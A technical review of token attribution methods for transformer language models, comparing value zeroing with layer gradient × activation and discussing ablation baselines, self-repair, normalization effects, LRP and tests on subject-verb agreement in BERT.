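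They suggest that this happens because a model's components often add vectors that point in similar directions, so removing one shortens the sum. If the contributions of single tokens also point in similar directions, cosine distance understates the importance of tokens that reinforce what the hidden state already contains, because it ignores changes in length. These tokens could include the ones that most strongly support the prediction.

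A shorter final state also has a direct effect on the output. The last normalization divides by the length, so it scales up whatever remains. With $S$ and $S'$ for the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ for the change in what the head itself contributes to the correct word's logit, Rushing and Nanda write the effect of removing a last-layer head as

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

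If the original logit is 15 and the state shrinks until $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.3 to the logit. Zeroing another head's output sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even though that head had supported the word.

Euclidean distance would register these changes of length, but not whether they help or harm the prediction.

### Zero as the baseline

A zero vector looks like the absence of a token, but it can remove more than the token's own information. Suppose every value vector in a head is the sum of a part $\bar{v}^h$ that all tokens share and a part $d_j^h$ specific to token $j$. Since the attention weights sum to one, the shared part reaches the output in full wherever the attention goes:

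$$\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}^h \big(\bar{v}^h + d_j^h\big) = \bar{v}^h + \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}^h d_j^h$$

The shared part of the value vectors, $\bar{v}^h$, therefore contains no information about which tokens the model used. The bias $b_V^h$ in BERT and GPT-2 is one example of such a shared part. Yet zeroing $v_j^h$ also removes $\alpha_{i,j}^h \bar{v}^h$, so value zeroing attributes the shared part to tokens in proportion to their attention weights. This reintroduces some of the problem with treating attention weights as attributions.

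For example, let the residual path carry (0, 1) and the shared part be (2, 0). Token A has an attention weight of 0.2 and a specific part of (0, 3). Token B has a weight of 0.8 and no specific part. The output is (2, 1.6). Zeroing A gives a distance of 0.007 and zeroing B gives 0.204, so B takes 97% of the two tokens' combined score. If we replace each token's value vector with the shared part instead of zero, A's distance is 0.022 and B's is exactly zero. This reverses the ranking and better reflects what the tokens contributed.

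Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference set, and resampled ablation replaces it with the activation from another, randomly chosen text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compared both with setting the activation to zero, on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John".

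"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" distinguishes two ways an ablation can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, for instance by producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, the paper uses optimal ablation, which replaces a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage. No constant carries information about the input, so any further damage from using zero or the mean instead must come from spoofing.

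| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names, so it changes little besides the information that the task requires. For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, and its ranking of the components was also the least similar to the counterfactual ranking. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise found zero ablation too aggressive. Reducing a model to the components needed for one task meant keeping more of them with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

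These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for value zeroing. Li and Janson replaced the entire output of a head or block, while value zeroing removes only one token's contribution to a sum. Contributions close to zero are common in normal use because many attention weights are close to zero. The risk should be greatest for tokens with large weights. Zeroing the value vector of a token with a weight of 0.9 leaves weights that sum to only 0.1, while in normal use they always sum to 1.

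None of the usual alternatives is neutral for every text either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help a model to judge statements true or false. They place each replacement value $v$ on a scale defined by the neuron's activation $a$ on a statement and its activation $a'$ on a matching statement of the opposite truth value:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

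On the scale $\lambda$, the original activation is at +1, the opposite statement's activation is at −1, and their midpoint is at 0. If a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false one, setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -5$. This pushes the neuron well past its value for the false statement, which does far more than remove the signal for "true". If the two activations are 1 and −1, zero is neutral. Replacing the activation with the mean is close to neutral on average but not for every pair, and the effect of using a resampled value depends on the text it came from.

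Zero is a practical baseline because it needs no reference texts and gives the same score every time, while means depend on the texts chosen and resampled values give noisy scores. Value patching is the closest thing to a counterfactual baseline for value vectors, and its broad agreement with value zeroing suggests that zero didn't badly distort the ranking of the cues in BERT and GPT-2. But patching requires a matched text, which is easy to write for gender and hard for most other questions.

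### Compensation in later layers

Value zeroing stops at the output of the layer it alters. If the altered forward pass continued, later layers could make up for part of what was removed, a behaviour known as self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers respond when one layer is ablated, using a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to that logit. They named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the logit, also lowered it less.

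In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the ablated layer's direct contribution and the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't explain this recovery because the model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. They attribute possibly 30% of the repair to the final normalization scaling up what remained, and another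 part to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair after damage is opposition that was already present. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the true-or-false judgement. They then varied the strength of these neurons' signal and measured the contributions of 81 later units. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. Weakening the signal therefore also weakens the opposition to it, which can look like repair even if no backup switches on after damage.

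In Ahmad and colleagues' audit, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. The two figures may be compatible, because swapping a neuron's signal for its opposite doesn't have to shorten the hidden state, whereas removing a head usually does. The audit's finding also comes mostly from one task, with units chosen for their connection to words about truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 isn't an estimate for the whole model.

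All three studies ablated layers, heads or neurons. Zeroing one token's value vector in one layer is a smaller change, so their percentages don't apply directly. If similar compensation occurs, value zeroing understates how much the prediction depends on a token. With 70% repair, a change that would have lowered the logit by 1 would lower it by only 0.3. Uniform repair would preserve the ranking of tokens, but the variation that Rushing and Nanda found suggests that the ranking could change.

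Leaving out the later layers is an advantage, however, when studying context mixing. A token can shape a representation even if the later layers could produce nearly the same output without it. That token would look unimportant in a test that measures only the final output.

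## Where layer gradient × activation misstates a token's importance

Treating a layer gradient × activation score as the effect of zeroing a hidden state assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the state shrinks to zero. Transformers violate this assumption in several places, so the score can be too small, too large or have the wrong sign. Researchers have mostly tested these errors and their fixes at the input embeddings. The causes of the errors are also present at hidden layers, but the measured improvements may not carry over.

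### Saturation

A function saturates when its output stops responding to further increases in its input. For example, $f(x) = \min(1, x)$ has zero slope at $x = 2$, so gradient × activation gives $2 \times 0 = 0$, even though setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Attention's softmax saturates too. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and let $s$ be the difference between their scaled query-key products. The first token's attention weight and its slope are

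$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{ds} = \alpha(1 - \alpha)$$

At $s = 6$, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025, so the estimate, slope times $s$, is 0.015. Setting $s$ to zero would lower the weight to 0.5, a change of 0.498, which is about 34 times the estimate.

Saturation does not affect the part of the score that comes through the token's value vector, because the head's output is linear in the value vectors once the attention weights are fixed. It removes only the influence through queries and keys, which value zeroing leaves out by design. In a head with weights near 0 or 1, both methods therefore miss this influence, although gradient × activation includes it in principle.

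In *AtP* (2024), Kramár and colleagues identified saturated attention as one of two causes of false negatives in attribution patching, which are components with a small estimated effect but a large real one. For queries and keys, they recompute the softmax with the replacement value and apply the linear approximation only from the attention weights onwards. In the example, this would use the true change of 0.498. The fix works for a single query or key, but a whole hidden state also feeds the value vectors, the residual path and all later layers, so recomputing one softmax would not correct its score.

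### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight path. The path runs from a baseline $x'$ to the actual vectors $x$, which can be embeddings or the hidden states after a layer. Token $j$'s score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j} F\big(x' + \gamma (x - x')\big)\, d\gamma$$

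For $\min(1, x)$ at $x = 2$ with a baseline of zero, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input, 2, gives the correct attribution of 1. In the softmax example, three gradients at $s = 1$, 3 and 5 are enough to give 0.497.

The scores also add up. By the chain rule, summing $(x_j - x'_j) \cdot \nabla_{x_j} F$ over all tokens gives the derivative of $F$ along the path, and integrating that derivative gives the total change:

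$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j = F(x) - F(x')$$

Integrated gradients requires a separate forward and backward pass for each point on its path. In Huang and Chan's timings on film reviews, it took about ten times as long as input × gradient.

The user also has to choose a baseline, and in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue that a bad choice can bring the original problem back. Their example is $f(x) = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ with an input of (0, 0) and a baseline of (−1, −1). The function is flat along the whole path between them, so both integrated gradients and the plain gradient are zero, even though moving the input to (2.1, 0) would raise the output to 0.1.

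However, the output is zero at both ends of the path, so there is no change to attribute, and zero is the right answer for that baseline. The example shows that integrated gradients explains only the difference between the output at the input and the output at the chosen baseline.

### The final normalization

GPT-2 and Llama 3 normalize the last hidden state before computing the logits. This makes the summed score at that state vanish.

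Layer normalization divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so doubling the hidden state leaves the result unchanged. Llama 3 uses a variant that skips the subtraction of the mean, with the same consequence. Let $x$ be the predicting position's final hidden state and $F$ a logit or a difference of logits. If we ignore the small constant $\epsilon$ that keeps the division stable, then

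$$F(tx) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

$$x \cdot \nabla F(x) = 0$$

This is a case of Euler's theorem, which says that any function with $F(tx) = t^k F(x)$ satisfies $x \cdot \nabla F(x) = k F(x)$. Here $k = 0$, so $x \cdot \nabla F(x) = 0$. After the last layer, only one position can have a nonzero gradient, and $x \cdot \nabla F(x)$ is its summed score. The summed map is therefore zero at every position, even though the hidden state at that one position fully determines the prediction.

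With the L2 norm as the reduction, the map looks normal. Suppose the state is (3, 4), the normalization divides by the vector's length, and the logit is the first entry of the result, 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096) and the elementwise product is (0.384, −0.384), which has a sum of 0 and an L2 norm of 0.54. The second entry lowers the logit because it lengthens the vector, which shrinks the first entry after normalization. The L2 norm discards the signs of these two opposing effects, so the user can't tell from the map that they cancel.

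The same result applies however we divide the final state into parts. That state is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added to it. If we multiply each of these vectors by the gradient at the final state, the products must add up to zero whatever the logit is, so the parts that raise the logit exactly cancel the parts that lower it.

The exact cancellation does not apply to earlier hidden states. Scaling every position's state after layer 6 does not scale what the later layers add, so the final state can change direction, which can change the logit. The total of the summed scores at layer 6 measures how the output responds when those states grow relative to the later additions, not how much of the logit came from them.

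Integrated gradients with a zero baseline is a poor remedy at the final state. Nearly all of the logit's change along the path happens near zero, where the state is small enough for $\epsilon$ to matter. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, gradients at the midpoints of 10 equal steps recover only 0.8% of the change in the normalized vector, and 50 steps recover 18%. A baseline that differs from the actual state in direction, such as an average hidden state, avoids the problem.

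### Conservation and layer-wise relevance propagation

An attribution is conservative if its scores add up to the output that they explain. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output value back through the network, imposes this at every layer. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes it, the contributions of the neurons in each layer sum to the logit. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ik}$ and outputs $y_k$, the proportional split described earlier gives each input the relevance

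$$R(x_i) = \sum_k \frac{x_i w_{ik}}{\sum_{m} x_{m} w_{mk}} R(y_k)$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron's value of 4, and the neuron has a relevance of 8, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 2.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, asked which parts of a transformer break conservation when the scores come from gradient × input. Their algebra compares the total score at a component's input with the total at its output, so it applies at any layer. For layer normalization they found

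$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

With the variance and $\epsilon$ used above, 1/100,000 of the total relevance remains after the normalization. This extends the Euler result to every normalization in the network. In a pre-norm layer, the residual path carries relevance around the normalization, but in a post-norm layer all of it has to pass through, so the total shrinks to a tiny fraction each time and the sums in lower layers have no fixed relation to the output.

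Attention causes the opposite error. It multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the input, and the gradient includes both dependencies. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and −1, their keys are the same numbers, and the query is 1. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the head's output is 0.76. If we take this output as $F$, gradient × activation gives the two tokens 1.18 in total and the query 0.42. The sum is 1.60, more than twice the output. In Ali and colleagues' equation, the excess is twice the attention-weighted covariance between the query-key products and the inputs, multiplied by the gradient at the head's output.

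Their repair treats the attention weights and each normalization's scaling factor as constants during the backward pass. Attention and normalization then become linear, and ordinary gradient × input on the altered network follows the LRP rule for both. Implementing the repair takes a few stop-gradient calls, and it ran slightly faster than the plain version. In the (3, 4) example, the gradient becomes (0.2, 0), and the scores sum to 0.6, which equals the logit.

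Ali and colleagues ran two tests on text classifiers. One starts from a text made entirely of placeholders, restores the highest-scoring tokens first, and averages the correct class's probability across the steps. The other replaces tokens with placeholders, starting with those that have the smallest absolute scores, and measures the squared change in the logits.

| Backward pass | SST-2, restoring (higher is better) | SST-2, replacing (lower is better) | IMDb, restoring | IMDb, replacing |
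|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 | 0.87 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.911 | 0.77 |
| Constant normalization factor | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.935 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 | 0.65 |

Most of the gain comes from the normalization change. Both changes together beat the unchanged method on all nine datasets, seven of them text, but the attention change alone sometimes made the scores worse. All of these scores are for input embeddings.

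Holding the attention weights constant also means that queries and keys receive no relevance. The repaired method therefore leaves out a token's effect on where attention goes, as value zeroing does, and it restores conservation partly through this omission.

Early LRP implementations for transformers also lacked a rule for the nonlinear function in the feed-forward network, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods*. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extended LRP to attention layers, aiming to cover the whole model. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes the efficient form of LRP as input × gradient with small changes to the backward pass at nonlinear functions, attention and normalization.

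Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than existing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. It also scores hidden states, which makes it the closest corrected version of layer gradient × activation. Its scores still do not measure the effects of removal, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where LRP and leave-one-out results differ.

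A repaired gradient still gives only one score per position and layer, so it doesn't show which positions passed relevance to which. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* recovers these links by treating each hidden state's relevance as a new target and propagating it back one layer. To limit the number of backward passes, it packs many targets into one batch and drops those with little relevance. This produces a token-to-token map for each layer, as value zeroing does, but one that measures relevance to a particular prediction.

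### Interactions between tokens

Saturation and normalization can distort the score of a single token. Other errors appear only when several tokens change together. Let $\Delta$ be the change in all token vectors and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Pramanik and colleagues prove that the error of a purely linear estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\Delta^\top H(\xi)\, \Delta\big|$$

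where $\xi$ is some point between the original and the altered vectors. The identity is exact for any function with continuous second derivatives, so it covers hidden states as well as embeddings, though their experiments attribute to input tokens. They then separate the part that each token causes alone from the part that pairs of tokens cause together:

$$\Delta^\top H \Delta = \sum_i \Delta_i^\top H_{ii} \Delta_i + \sum_{i \neq j} \Delta_i^\top H_{ij} \Delta_j$$

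In the earlier example, the output is $ab$, with $a = 2$ from one token and $b = 3$ from another. The pair term accounts for the whole gap between the summed scores (12) and the effect of zeroing both tokens (6). Integrated gradients from zero gives each token 3. These scores add up to the correct total, but zeroing either token alone also lowers the output by 6, and no set of single-token scores can match both the total and these individual effects.

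Pramanik and colleagues also claim that if every eigenvalue of $H$ is at least $\mu$ in absolute value, the error is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$. This holds only if the eigenvalues all have the same sign. For the output $ab$ they are 1 and −1, so zeroing $a$ alone should produce an error of at least 2, yet the linear estimate is exactly right. The bound also contradicts their own remark that errors can be small where signs cancel. That leaves only the upper limit, which is loose for a change as large as zeroing a whole hidden state.

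Their method, HETA, combines three quantities for each token $i$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a rollout of attention weights and value vectors that ends at the predicted token. $S_i$ measures curvature using second derivatives, and $I_i$ is the shift in the predicted distribution when a placeholder replaces the token. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the experiments.

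HETA captures less of the interaction between tokens than its name suggests. Its estimate of $S_i$ perturbs only token $i$'s vector and measures the result only at token $i$, so it captures $H_{ii}$ but omits every $H_{ij}$. The appendix instead defines $S_i$ with these pair terms included. Masking captures some interactions because it removes a token while the others are present, but it needs a forward pass for each token. HETA's scores are also never negative, so they cannot show that a token made the prediction less likely.

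*AtP* also describes false negatives that occur when routes through the network cancel. Suppose a component raises a logit by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.9 through a later layer. The gradient adds the two and gives 0.1, and a 10% error in either route is several times larger than that. Kramár and colleagues' fix, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through a different layer on each backward pass and averages the absolute values of the results. If one of ten blocked layers carries the opposing route, the average is $(9 \times 0.1 + 5.0)/10 = 0.59$. The component now stands out, but GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer and loses the sign. These tests concern internal components such as attention heads and neurons, but a whole hidden state also has both kinds of route.

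### The wrong sign

Gradient × activation uses the slope at a single point, so even its sign, which should show whether a token supports the prediction, can be wrong. For $F(x) = x - 0.3x^2$ at $x = 2$, the output is 0.8 and the slope is −0.2, so gradient × activation is −0.4. But setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 0.8, so the input supported the output and the score should be positive.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. For each input, they removed the token or image region with the largest absolute score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score's sign implied. They averaged over three kinds of removal: deleting the token, zeroing the attention to it, and replacing it with a mask.

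| Method | Wrong sign, other attention models | Wrong sign, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention weights × vector norms | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention weights × their gradients | 6.9% | 28.7% |

On transformers, the sign of input × gradient was no better than chance at showing whether a token supports or opposes the prediction. Integrated gradients did barely better than scores based on vector norms, which are always positive and so fail whenever the top token opposes the prediction. Value zeroing and gradient × activation with the L2 norm have the same limitation.

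The test used VisualBERT and LXMERT, two encoders that answer questions about images, so the 50.1% is not an estimate for current decoders. It is not direct evidence about hidden layers either. The test also covered only the top-scoring input in each case.

Ali and colleagues' work from the same year suggests that gradients through the attention weights and normalization factors are a cause. In one of their image classifiers, the sum of the gradient × input scores tended to fall as the output rose. When they treated the weights and factors as constants, the sum followed the output closely. They did not run the sign test, so how well this change corrects the signs of individual scores is unknown.

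LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, includes a hidden-layer example in which Llama 3.1 8B is given the text "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my" and predicts "dogs". In the later layers, the beginning-of-text token has a negative score. LXT's documentation interprets this as a sign that the token's hidden state lowers the logit for "dogs", and suggests that the model may use this position as a scratch pad. Zeroing the hidden state and rerunning the later layers would test whether it lowers the logit, which a negative slope alone does not establish.

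### Noise from the layers above

The gradient at the embeddings is a product of slopes from every layer, so small irregularities multiply. Consider a network of 12 identical layers, each a residual connection plus a small ripple:

$$h(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(50x)$$

The whole network changes its input by less than 0.07. But the slope of each layer varies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the slope of the network between $0.5^{12}$ and $1.5^{12}$. At two inputs only 0.06 apart, the scores differ by a factor of more than 500,000:

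| Input | Effect of zeroing it | Score with 12 layers above | Score with 3 layers above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.948 | 1.948 | 0.0005 | 0.24 |
| 2.011 | 2.011 | 261 | 6.8 |

Ripples in real layers do not line up this neatly, so the example exaggerates the effect. It does show that a later layer can give steadier scores because fewer slopes are multiplied together.

Evidence for this in real models is mostly indirect. Liu and colleagues varied the number of nonlinear layers in recurrent and convolutional attention models on two sentiment datasets, and almost every method gave wrong signs more often as depth increased. Attention weights × their gradients, computed at the last attention layer, had the wrong sign far less often than input × gradient. This fits the idea, but the comparison changes the quantity as well as the layer. Zhang and Wang's finding that most of the error in attribution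 patching comes from the rest of the network is also consistent with it. None of these studies measured gradient noise layer by layer in a transformer.

In translation, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that gradient × activation at the last encoder layer was more useful to a student model than input × gradient or integrated gradients. This could be because the scores are less noisy, or because the decoder uses that layer's output directly, which places the scores close to the alignment between source and target words. But moving to a later layer has the drawbacks described earlier. The hidden states hold more information from other words, and in a decoder-only model the scores of earlier positions shrink.

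## Tests on sentences with a known cue word

Most of the errors described so far follow from the two methods' definitions. To test the scores on real text, researchers need sentences where they know beforehand which word the model has to use, such as sentences with grammatical agreement. In "The keys near the door ___ old", the choice between "were" and "was" depends on "keys", so "keys" is the cue word. "Door" is an attractor, a noun of the opposite number that could mislead the model.

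*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* used 4,276 agreement sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical. It kept half of them for testing and masked the word in each sentence that has to agree. The model had to prefer the correct form (the target) to the wrong one (the foil). The paper tested three encoder-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, both as pre-trained and after fine-tuning on the task. The cue alignment test covered all three, but the probing and blank-out tests covered only BERT.

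The tests compared value zeroing with attention weights, several norm-based scores and three gradient methods. The single-layer gradient scores used the gradient of the correct word's output with respect to the hidden states at each layer, so the single-layer results listed under gradient × input are results for layer gradient × activation.

### Cue alignment

Cue alignment measures how much of a method's score goes to the cue word. For the masked position in a given layer, each method produces one score $S_i$ per token. Let $\xi_i$ be 1 if token $i$ belongs to the cue and 0 otherwise. The alignment is the dot product

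$$S \cdot \xi = \sum_i S_i \xi_i$$

which is the cue's share if the scores add up to one. The researchers also calculated average precision, which uses only the ranking. With a single cue token it equals 1 divided by the cue's rank, so a cue in third place gets 0.33.

In every layer of BERT, value zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other context mixing scores on both measures. Attention weights did worse than random scores. Norms did much better, but extending them with the residual connection and the first normalization lowered their alignment with the cue. The gradient methods highlighted the cue only in early layers.

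The dot product favours methods that concentrate their scores. Suppose the cue adds a vector of length 3 and nine other tokens add vectors of length 1. A score based on length gives the cue 3/12, or 25%, while a score based on squared length gives it 9/18, or 50%, with the same ranking. For small changes, cosine distance grows with the square of the change, so part of value zeroing's lead on the dot product could come from the scale of its scores. Average precision avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking.

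A more serious problem is the assumption that a good score should favour the cue in every layer. The model has to use the cue somewhere, but it doesn't have to copy information straight from the cue to the masked position. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested this in BERT on sentences from Wikipedia in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. When they stopped the masked verb from attending to its subject over a range of layers, accuracy fell by only about 10%. When they stopped every token from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40%. Much of the information about number therefore reached the verb through other tokens. A faithful score would assign those tokens high values, which cue alignment would count as errors.

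Cutting attention in only one layer had almost no effect in the experiment, so a high value zeroing score for the cue in one layer does not necessarily mean that the prediction depends on the information transferred from the cue in that layer.

### Probing for number in each layer

Probing means training a small classifier, the probe, to read a property from hidden states. Here the probe predicted whether the masked word should be singular or plural. If it succeeds at the masked position, the information about number must have come from other positions, since the mask itself carries none.

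*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses minimum description length (MDL), which rewards a probe for learning from few examples as well as for being right. The researchers computed it with the online coding of Voita and Titov (2020), which goes through the labelled examples in blocks. The probe trains on the blocks so far and predicts the labels in the next one. Each label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A guess at 50% costs 1 bit, and a correct prediction at 90% costs 0.15 bits. MDL is the total cost. For $N$ examples and $K$ possible labels,

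$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{MDL}}$$

A probe that guesses at random gets a compression of 1. In fine-tuned BERT, compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. A compression of 2.45 means that each label takes an average of 0.41 bits to encode.

The researchers then correlated compression with cue alignment, measured by the dot product, across BERT's layers. They hypothesized that a reliable score should give the cue more weight in layers where the probe does better.

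| Method | Correlation with probing, pre-trained | Correlation with probing, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Norms | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Norms with residual | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Norms with residual and first normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| GlobEnc, without rollout | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| ALTI, without rollout | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Gradient × input at each layer | −0.96 | −0.99 |
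| Integrated gradients at each layer | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| DeepLift at each layer | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |

ALTI is another context mixing score, from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. DeepLift is related to gradient × input and compares each activation with its value on a reference input.

BERT-base has 12 layers, so each correlation is computed from about 12 points. If the layers were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.1 to 0.9 for value zeroing's correlation of 0.65, and −0.1 to 0.85 for the norms' correlation of 0.52. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The data are therefore insufficient to tell whether value zeroing and norms differ on this test.

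A score can also correlate highly with compression merely because it rises with depth. These are Spearman correlations, which compare only how the two measures rank the layers. Compression rises steadily with depth, so correlating a score with compression is the same as correlating it with the layer number. A rule that ignored the model and gave the cue 1% in layer 1, 2% in layer 2 and so on would get a correlation of 1.00.

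### Does the negative correlation count against gradients?

The researchers concluded from the values near −1 that gradient methods are unreliable for analysing single layers and for finding the tokens that matter in context mixing. However, a correlation of −0.99 means that the cue's gradient score falls with almost perfect regularity as probing improves. An unreliable score should behave like random scores and correlate with nothing, so this pattern needs an explanation.

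As explained earlier, the cue's gradient score should fall once its information has moved to the masked position, which is also when the probe should start to succeed there. The three-layer toy model from the discussion of layer scores, in which layer 2 makes this transfer, shows how far this goes:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Correlation with the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue's information at the predicting position | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
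| Change there when the cue's value is zero | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × activation of the cue | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Both methods describe this model correctly, but value zeroing scores 0.5 and gradient × activation scores −1. Even value zeroing scores below 1 because it measures what arrives in each layer, while a probe measures everything that has arrived so far.

Two studies that edited hidden states suggest that BERT behaves similarly. Lasri and colleagues trained linear probes for number, then removed from the hidden state every direction the probes could use. Removing number at the subject, the cue word, harmed agreement only up to layer 8, while removing it at the masked verb harmed agreement only after layer 9. The number information a probe could extract at the masked verb rose over the first seven layers, and probing there was nearly perfect before agreement stopped depending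 on the subject's position.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed the number instead of removing it. They found up to eight directions that separate singular from plural subjects and moved the hidden state to the opposite side along each. Their sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". Only "author" shows whether the main verb should be singular or plural, much like the cue in the BLiMP sentences. Changing the subject's hidden state at any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero, so BERT relied entirely on that position. At layer 12, changing the masked verb's state along directions learned at that position brought accuracy down to 7.6%. Their main experiment gave similar results on 25 versions of BERT trained from different random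 starting points.

Both studies establish that dependence moves from the cue to the masked position. Neither computed gradient × activation or used the BLiMP sentences, so they do not establish that gradient scores follow the move accurately. A correlation of −0.99 requires the gradient score to fall in nearly every layer, and Lasri and colleagues did find a gradual decline in dependence on the subject. The later the layer at which they erased number from the subject, the less information the verb's position lost, until the effect disappeared after layer 8. In Hao and Linzen's results, dependence on the subject looks constant from layer 0 to layer 6, but their measure would hide a gradual decline because accuracy near zero cannot fall further.

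The researchers' conclusion is therefore partly right. Gradient × activation does not measure context mixing, so it is the wrong method for finding the layer in which the masked position takes in the cue. But the test is no evidence that the method mismeasures how much the output depends on the cue's state at a layer. One could check this by ablating the cue's hidden state at each layer and comparing the change in output with the gradient score.

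It is fairer to compare value zeroing with the increase in compression from one layer to the next. In fine-tuned BERT, compression jumps at layers 4 and 9, where value zeroing also gave the cue a higher score. This match is better evidence for value zeroing than the correlation of 0.64, although it is based on only two jumps.

### The blank-out test

The third evaluation asked whether the scores predict the effect of removing a word from the input. The researchers replaced one token at a time with a placeholder and recorded how far the probability of the correct form dropped. They computed this probability from the logits of the target and the foil alone, $z_t$ and $z_f$:

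$$b_i = p(e) - p(e \setminus e_i), \qquad p = \frac{\exp(z_t)}{\exp(z_t) + \exp(z_f)}$$

Here $e$ is the full sequence of input embeddings, and $e \setminus e_i$ is the same sequence with token $i$ blanked out. In one sentence with "were" and "is" as BERT's options, blanking out the cue word "pictures" lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99.

This test needs one score per input token for the whole model. The researchers took gradient scores at the embeddings and combined the layers of the other methods by rollout. The rank correlations with $b_i$ in BERT were:

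| Method | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.19 | 0.14 |
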